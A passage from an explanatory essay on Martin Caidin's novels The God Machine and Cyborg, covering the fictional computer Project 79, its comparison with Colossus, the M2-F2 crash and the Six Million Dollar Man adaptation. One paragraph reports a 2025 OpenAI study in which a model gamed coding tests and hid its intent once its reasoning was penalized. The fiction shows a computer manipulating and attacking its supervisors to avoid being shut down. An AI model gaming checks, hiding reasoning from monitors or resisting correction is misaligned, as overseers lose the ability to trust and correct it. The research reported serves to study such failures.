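The novel fills this gap with hypnosis, which is also weaker than the plot requires. Hypnosis makes some people more responsive to suggestion, but people differ widely in how strongly they respond, and it doesn't make them obedient. In 1965 the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked six deeply hypnotized volunteers to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid and throw acid at an assistant. Five complied, but so did all six people in a comparison group who were only pretending to be hypnotized.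 The subjects assumed, correctly, that the experimenters had taken precautions.

That result weakens Caidin's mechanism but makes his situation more believable. People will do alarming things without a trance if they trust the institution that asks them to. The staff of a secret defense project already trust their computer, so they would probably have obeyed it to a good degree if it had just issued recommendations.

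### A conscious machine or literal orders

Readers disagree about why Project 79 seeks control. In the ThriftBooks summary, Rand realizes that the computer is "fully sentient", and the 2021 blog review refers to its "malignant consciousness". A reader on the Goodreads page for *The God Machine* also describes a sentient entity with its own motivations and desires. Vineyard writes only that the computer may have achieved true artificial intelligence.

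In *Re: $6 Million Man*, a post to an internet newsgroup on space history, the programmer Henry Spencer (1998) read the book in the opposite way. In his account the computer remains "a big fast moron, mindlessly following the orders it was given". It doesn't develop a consciousness or initiative of its own, or even interpret its purpose liberally. The orders were plausible, but the people who gave them did not foresee their implications. Spencer thought Caidin had got this "spot on", and the book was one of only two Caidin novels he had kept.

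To follow Spencer's reading, suppose the computer has orders to find a strategy that keeps the United States safe whatever its enemies do. No strategy can guarantee this while leaders on both sides are free to panic, bluff or change their minds. A human planner would accept that freedom as fixed, but a computer that hasn't been told to do so can treat it as something to change. This is close to the fan page's account, in which the machine concludes that it can produce rational collective behavior by removing irrationality, democracy and free will. The computer also has a reason to kill Rand, who could stop it before it has carried out its orders.

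The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the ThriftBooks summary calls the computer sentient, while Spencer explains its motive. The summaries that go into any detail mostly support him on motive. Even in the ThriftBooks summary, the computer is looking for a more reliable way to do the job its managers gave it, and another Goodreads reader, writing in 2013, describes a computer that takes its directives "to their logical limit". It is harder to say whether Caidin also meant the computer to be conscious. Rand tells the story, so the word "sentient" may reflect only what he comes to believe.

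The same Goodreads reader found the machine's behavior illogical, because it goes to extremes where a subtler approach would work better. This is a fair complaint about the murder attempts, which confirm Rand's suspicions. The complaint is stronger if the machine is a brilliant conscious schemer than if it is Spencer's fast moron, which might well be clumsy. The attempts may also be there simply because a thriller needs them.

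The novel's warning depends on whether the danger lies in the computer's consciousness or in its orders. If consciousness is the danger, the builders' mistake was to create a mind at all, and the project is safe until the machine wakes up. If the orders are the danger, the people who wrote them are responsible, and a machine with no inner life is just as threatening. They also made the computer nearly impossible to correct. In del Rey's account, they protected it from tampering by enemies or saboteurs, and that protection also shuts out Rand when he needs to turn it off.

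*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, describes a milder case of a machine meeting the letter of a requirement. A model in training had to write code that would pass a set of tests. It sometimes passed without solving the problem, for example by making the program quit before all the tests had run. When the researchers penalized it for writing about such plans in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intent and kept taking shortcuts. Like the builders of Project 79, the researchers got what they had specified instead of what they wanted. But OpenAI's model was responding to a training signal, while Project 79 carries out explicit orders, and the model took shortcuts to get through coding tasks, not to control people. The researchers could also detect and report the cheating,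 whereas Rand has no proof.

Caidin's papers may show which reading he intended. The American Heritage Center has his working continuity (a plan of the plot), working notes and galley proofs for the novel.

### The comparison with *Colossus*

The British novelist D. F. Jones had published a similar story two years earlier. In *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives control of its nuclear defense to a computer designed by Charles Forbin. The Soviet Union has a counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines link up. According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, they gain control of the world's nuclear arsenals, and Colossus imprisons Forbin. Kirkus Reviews (1967) described the machines as capable of "free thought...and threats" and praised Jones for "precision and assurance".

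Colossus rules by threat. Everyone knows it is in charge and what it will do if they disobey, and Forbin remains free to hate and plot against it. The threat also doesn't depend on doubtful science, because the missiles existed in 1966 and governments were already using them to threaten each other.

Project 79 works in secret, and its victims don't know they are victims. This makes Caidin's premise less plausible but gives it a point that *Colossus* lacks. A government could respond to Jones's novel by never connecting a computer to its missiles, but that precaution wouldn't stop Project 79, which has no missiles. Its builders rely on human supervisors as the safeguard, and it attacks those supervisors. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision, as the Air Force did with SAGE, doesn't help if the computer can influence that person.

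The *Computers* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists both novels among stories of huge computers with "delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up". The description suits Colossus better, because Project 79 starts with very little power and, if Spencer is right, has no delusions.

### Editions and reception

The Kirkus reviewer complained of "leaden" stretches, mocked the computer's all-capitals messages, and placed the book's likely audience somewhere between *Argosy*, a men's adventure magazine, and *Scientific American*. The hardcover still went into a second printing, which Author Wars' *The God Machine* lists at 316 pages and $5.95. Bantam's 75-cent paperback followed in February 1969. The German publisher Heyne published Wulf H. Bergner's translation the same year as *Der grosse Computer* ("The Big Computer"). Baen reissued the novel in June 1989. That edition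 still has a 1968 copyright date, so Caidin probably did not rewrite it as he had rewritten *Marooned*.

Del Rey reviewed the Bantam edition in November 1969. He knew Caidin slightly from appearing with him on an all-night radio program, and remembered the letters Caidin wrote to science fiction magazines as a young fan. Vineyard's remark that Caidin was never really part of the science fiction community therefore needs some qualification.

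Del Rey found the prose smoother and the characters better developed than in Caidin's earlier work. He thought the book's real purpose was to show "how it really is in the world of burgeoning military power", and that the ending interfered with it. He found Caidin's device for the last fight ingenious but contrived, and felt that the main theme "suffers badly" during the fight. He still recommended the book and hoped Caidin would return to the theme. His criticism fits the plot as others describe it, because the story is about bad orders and should end with somebody being held responsible for them, but it ends with a man fighting his way into a machine.

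Vineyard compares Rand's narration to the crime novels of Mickey Spillane for its violence and sex scenes. He considers the novel less thoughtful than *Colossus* but finds no fault with its storytelling. The 2021 blog reviewer was less impressed by the pace, finding that after a fast opening the book turns to long discussions of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) and of how a thinking computer might differ from a person. He also objected that the women in the novel are servants, sex objects or both.

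The novel appeared four days before the premiere of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose murderous computer HAL 9000 soon became far better known. One admirer on Goodreads wrote that the book "rather vanished without a trace". Its 80 ratings there average about 3.4 out of 5.

Spencer was answering Dwayne Day, a space historian, who had called Caidin an underrated hack writer and estimated that "about two thirds" of the technical material in his books was right. Spencer, who had read many of the books as a boy, put the figure lower. He called the computer technology in *The God Machine* "ludicrous" but did not list the faults. Computers of the time, for example, had no radioactive cores and could not have held more than a tiny fraction of the world's knowledge. The Control Data 6600, among the fastest machines then in use, performed about three million calculations a second and had less than one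 megabyte of main memory.

He therefore thought that Caidin, whose fiction's selling point was its hardware, had the machine wrong but the reason for its behavior right. The novel also discusses bionics, engineering modeled on living systems, which Caidin used four years later in *Cyborg*.

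## Cyborg and the later stories of people joined to machines

The technical terms behind Caidin's best-known novel, "cyborg" and "bionics", both came into use in 1960. In *Cyborgs and Space*, published that September in the magazine *Astronautics*, Clynes and Kline (1960) argued that altering an astronaut's body made more sense than surrounding him with an artificial piece of Earth. They compared a sealed cabin to the small supply of water a fish might carry if it tried to live on land.

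They used "cyborg" to mean a body with added devices that regulate it without the person's attention, so that it can live in a new environment. One example was a pump, already used in rats and rabbits, that sits under the skin and slowly releases a drug. A sensor could measure blood pressure, and the dose could depend on how far it was from the value best suited to space. They also imagined a fuel cell that would turn carbon dioxide back into oxygen and make breathing unnecessary.

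Clynes and Kline wanted these devices to work automatically because an astronaut who had to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive would become "a slave to the machine". They made an exception for psychotic episodes. An astronaut having one might refuse medication, so they wanted a crewmate, or someone on Earth, to be able to trigger the injection from the device in his body.

The US Air Force held the first symposium on bionics in the same month, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. History of Information's *The First Symposium on Bionics Occurs* gives the published report's title as *Living prototypes—the key to new technology*. According to Time's *Science*, the aim was to study living creatures to improve machines. *Bionics*, an editorial for electronics engineers (Lippke, 1960), quoted Major Jack Steele of the base's biomedical laboratory, who said that biologists knew "a great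 many answers but very few questions" of use to designers.

Caidin reversed the Air Force's idea by having surgeons use machines to improve a man. According to the *Bionics* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, this is now the usual meaning of "bionics". His hero is a cyborg only in a loose sense, because he moves his artificial limbs deliberately and doesn't need them to stay alive.

### The crash of the M2-F2

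*Cyborg* opens with the crash of a lifting body, the kind of wingless aircraft used for the rescue in the 1969 version of *Marooned*. A real lifting body, the M2-F2, had crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California on May 10, 1967.

The engineer Dale Reed, who watched the accident on a control-room monitor, explains in NASA's *Wingless Flight* why the M2-F2 was so hard to fly. To roll right, the pilot raised a flap at the right rear of the body. The air pressure that pushed that side down also pushed outward on the right tail fin, which swung the nose left. So the designers linked the rudders to the roll control and gave the pilot a small wheel to adjust the strength of the link. The correct setting changed with the craft's speed and angle. With too much rudder at high speed, the pilot's corrections could make the craft swing harder from side to side.

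Bruce Peterson, a NASA test pilot, dropped away from a B-52 bomber in the M2-F2 at 44,000 feet. At 7,000 feet the craft began rolling back and forth at more than 200 degrees per second. He stopped the motion by raising the nose, but by then he was heading for a part of the dry lakebed that had no markings for judging his height. A rescue helicopter in his path also distracted him. He lowered the landing gear about half a second too late, and the craft hit the ground and turned over six times.

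Reed puts its speed at over 250 miles per hour. *The Real "Bionic Man"* (Macknight, 2020), which is based partly on an interview with Peterson, gives 217. Peterson had a fractured skull, a broken hand and severe facial injuries, and later lost the sight of his right eye to an infection. A heavy metal frame that the designers had added around the cockpit as ballast probably saved his life. He returned to NASA as an engineer and continued to fly.

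*The Crash of the M2-F2*, a page on the aviation history site Check-Six.com, states that Caidin witnessed the accident and that it inspired the novel. The Space Review says only that he "reportedly" saw it. Neither cites a source. Reed doesn't mention Caidin, and Macknight names the test pilot Milt Thompson as a witness but not Caidin. They could easily have left out a visiting writer, so these omissions don't disprove the story, but no first-hand evidence supports it. Caidin could also have learned about the crash from colleagues or from NASA's film.

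The novel clearly draws on the lifting-body program, though sources differ on the name of its aircraft. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2021) identifies it as the M2-F2. The publisher's description on Open Library's *Cyborg* page calls it the M3F3, which is close to M2-F3, the name NASA gave the real M2-F2 after rebuilding it.

### Steve Austin's new body

Arbor House published *Cyborg* in April 1972. Its protagonist, Steve Austin, is a 32-year-old test pilot and former astronaut who flew on Apollo 17 and was the last man to walk on the Moon. The real Apollo 17 did not fly until that December.

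The crash tears off Austin's left arm, crushes his legs, breaks his ribs and skull and drives a piece of metal into his left eye. Schlock Value's *Cyborg* (2021), the fullest account of the plot, calls the description of these injuries gruesome. Two doctors rebuild him: Rudy Wells, who is his friend, and Michael Killian, who does most of the bionic work.

| Part | In the novel | On television |
|---|---|---|
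| Legs | Beat Olympic running records; can carry an oxygen tank and swim fins | Faster, without the diving equipment |
| Arm | Left; crushing strength, steel plates in the hand, poison darts in the middle finger | Right; stronger, without the darts |
| Left eye | Removable camera; Austin can't see with it | Restores his sight and can zoom in |
| Skull | Steel plate | Omitted |
| Rib | Radio transmitter | Omitted |

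Cavalcade of Awesome's *Bionic Reviews* (2012) also describes a laser in the eye. The other detailed reviews mention only a camera, so the reviewer may have been thinking of a sequel.

Caidin explains all this at great length. *Cyborg (The Six Million Dollar Man)* (2026), a review on the pulp fiction blog Glorious Trash, complains that Austin, lying in bed with one limb left, hears a passing remark about red blood cells and asks how they work. The Schlock Value reviewer was more patient with the technology and found it believable as speculation from the early 1970s.

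Austin can use only as much of his bionic arm's strength as his remaining bones can bear, however good the engineering is, because the arm pushes back on his body as hard as it pushes on anything else. If he holds up a steel beam weighing 300 kilograms, a force of about 2,900 newtons passes through his shoulder and spine on its way to his bionic legs.

The legs and the arm replace what Austin lost, and he would want them in any life he chose. The dart gun and the camera in his artificial eye are useful only to a spy. The eye is the clearest example of a part built for the government's needs rather than his, because it takes photographs but leaves him still blind in that eye.

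### The price of the operation

The money comes from the Office of Special Operations (OSO), a secret government agency. Schlock Value and The PorPor Books Blog report that the novel gives the cost as six million dollars, while Glorious Trash says it never states an exact sum. Schlock Value's account is probably right, because its reviewer was reading partly to see whether the book named a price.

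In return, OSO wants an agent. Oscar Goldman, the official behind the project, recruits Wells to rebuild Austin, and Wells then helps persuade Austin to accept the arrangement. Austin tried to kill himself after the crash, and he resents his new limbs. He argues with his doctors and wavers over whether to take part. He finally agrees, at least partly out of gratitude, according to *Cyborg*, a reader's review by Thomcat (2023).

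Austin's consent is weak because he has to choose between OSO's limbs and life without them, and Wells, the friend advising him, is working on OSO's project. Wells had also interfered in his life before there was any plan to rebuild him, by persuading his girlfriend, Jan, that she should leave him. The doctors treat sex as a test of his recovery and declare him mentally fit for secret work after he sleeps with a nurse.

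In the agency's defense, Austin already risked his life in government aircraft as a test pilot, so dangerous service isn't new to him. But a test pilot who resigns doesn't depend on his former employer for working legs. Austin loses one of his bionic legs on his first mission and has to rely on the people who built it for a replacement.

On that mission he photographs a Soviet submarine base in Surinam. He travels inside a mechanical dolphin, with a second as a decoy, and swims using his fins and built-in oxygen supply while a staged battle distracts the Soviets. Frogmen attack him, and he is willing to kill to escape.

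For the second mission, OSO sends Austin to a fictional Arab country, which reviewers spell both Afsir and Asfir, to steal a new Soviet fighter, the MiG-27. His partner is Tamara, an Israeli officer. Israel flies unmanned aircraft over the border, waits for the defenders to shoot them down, and uses this as an excuse to invade, which covers the pair's entry. Soldiers capture them and torture Austin, who breaks free and kills several people with his bionic hand. He and Tamara take the fighter, but it runs out of fuel and crashes in the desert. Austin finds an atomic bomb attached to it and photographs the bomb with his eye. The two nearly die of thirst before rescuers reach them.

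Glorious Trash asks why this job needs a cyborg, and why OSO would risk such an expensive one on it. The reviewer has a point, since Austin's most important qualification for stealing a fighter is that he can fly it, which he could have done with his original body. His bionic arm matters mainly when he needs to escape.

The novel also focuses much more on Austin's feelings about his body than on what he does with it. In the 318-page paperback, he doesn't become an agent until page 201. After that, The PorPor Books Blog notes, he has "no scruples" about killing. Schlock Value considers the portrayal of the Arab characters racist and says they appear mainly as a sexual threat to Tamara. This portrayal makes it easier for Caidin to pass over their deaths.

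### *The Six Million Dollar Man*

ABC broadcast the first television film in March 1973. It starred Lee Majors as Austin and used footage of Peterson's crash for Austin's accident. The first half follows the novel fairly closely, including the suicide attempt. The producers replaced Goldman with a colder official, Oliver Spencer, and both missions with a simpler one, in which Spencer sends Austin alone to Saudi Arabia to rescue a prisoner from extremists. The mission turns out to be a test, and in this respect the film is harsher than the book, because the agency risks Austin's life just to find out what he can do.

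Two more films followed that year, then a weekly series from 1974 to 1978. Goldman returned, played by Richard Anderson as a likable boss, though Glorious Trash describes the novel's Goldman as "clearly duplicitous". The series also toned down the killing. Mike Jahn, who turned some episodes into books, went back to Caidin's version of Austin. In one of Jahn's books, Austin shoots the villain with the dart finger instead of capturing him alive as he does in the episode.

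Caidin had been technical adviser on the film of *Marooned*, and he had a similar role on *The Six Million Dollar Man* as an uncredited consultant. He also appeared briefly in the show's last season. His papers at the American Heritage Center include an undated *Cyborg* screenplay and a study outline for *The Six Million Dollar Man*, so he may have tried to shape the adaptation himself. According to Thomcat, he did not write the famous opening lines about rebuilding Austin. The producers mainly took from him the character and the story of how Austin came to be rebuilt. *The Bionic Woman* (1976–1978) was not based on any of his books, but it credited him under an agreement with the studio, Universal.

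Peterson disliked seeing his accident on television every week. The Los Angeles Times' *Bruce Peterson, 72* quotes a 1975 interview in which he joked about his treatment: "I don't think it cost any $6 million to put me back together." NASA had paid the bills, and he did not know the total.

### The sequels and *Cyborg IV*

Caidin wrote three more Austin novels and kept them separate from the television stories. In *Operation Nuke* (1973), Austin infiltrates a racist organization that has destroyed a city in the Congo and plans to destroy Atlanta, according to Kirkus Reviews (1973). In *High Crystal* (1974), he goes to the Andes and finds an ancient highway and a crystal that works as a laser. Kirkus Reviews (1974) called the novel "long on action, short on sense".

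*Cyborg IV* (1975) is the most original of the three. Austin and the US Air Force's first woman astronaut travel to Skylab to recover equipment and find out how the Soviets are sabotaging American satellites. The government then connects Austin to the computer of a new satellite, so that he senses through its instruments and controls it with his mind. Kirkus Reviews (1975) wrote that "Steve becomes the satellite". Meanwhile, an enemy plans to use similar technology.

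Caidin worked quickly. An overview of the story in his papers is dated October 31, 1974, six months before publication. The satellite takes the place of Austin's body, so he would have little use for his artificial limbs. One Goodreads reader was disappointed that he never jumps, punches anyone or uses his camera eye.

Grasso (2018), in *Cyborg series*, an essay on the four books, says this novel fulfills the original promise of the cyborg. The novel does return the idea to space, where Clynes and Kline began. But they wanted equipment to run itself so that the astronaut could think about other things, while Austin has to become the equipment's mind. The plot also reverses that of *The God Machine*, in which the computer Project 79 takes control of its staff.

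Caidin returned to the theme outside the series. He supplied the original story for *Exo-Man* (1977), a television pilot about a paralyzed physicist who builds himself a suit of powered armor, but the pilot did not lead to a series. His book *ManFac* (1981) also joins a man closely to a machine, and MGM optioned the story in November 1980.

### Who commands the cyborg

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the forced closeness of human and machine in *ManFac* as "unambiguously positive". According to the same entry, Caidin assumed that humans "should and shall command" their link with the machine, an attitude that places him in the twentieth century.

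The Austin novels support the prediction. Austin controls his artificial limbs. Even in *Cyborg IV*, where he gives up more of his ordinary body than in the other novels, his mind directs the computer. Project 79 does command people, but its victims are not joined to it.

The value judgment is harder to apply, because "humans" could mean Austin or the people who employ him. Austin decides when to fire the dart, but Goldman chooses which country to send him to. Austin also controls the satellite, but he does so while carrying out a government mission. The problem does not arise in *Exo-Man*, because the physicist builds and owns his suit.

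Caidin must have seen the difficulty, because he spends so much of *Cyborg* on Austin's resentment and doubts. He resolves it by having Austin accept his role. At the end, while Austin and Tamara are recovering in hospital, Wells reflects that Austin has found himself. The Schlock Value reviewer saw no moment that explained this change, and Glorious Trash points out that Austin had already decided to live, a few hundred pages earlier. His survival in the desert may show that he wants to live, but it doesn't settle whether OSO had any right to make his new body conditional on service.
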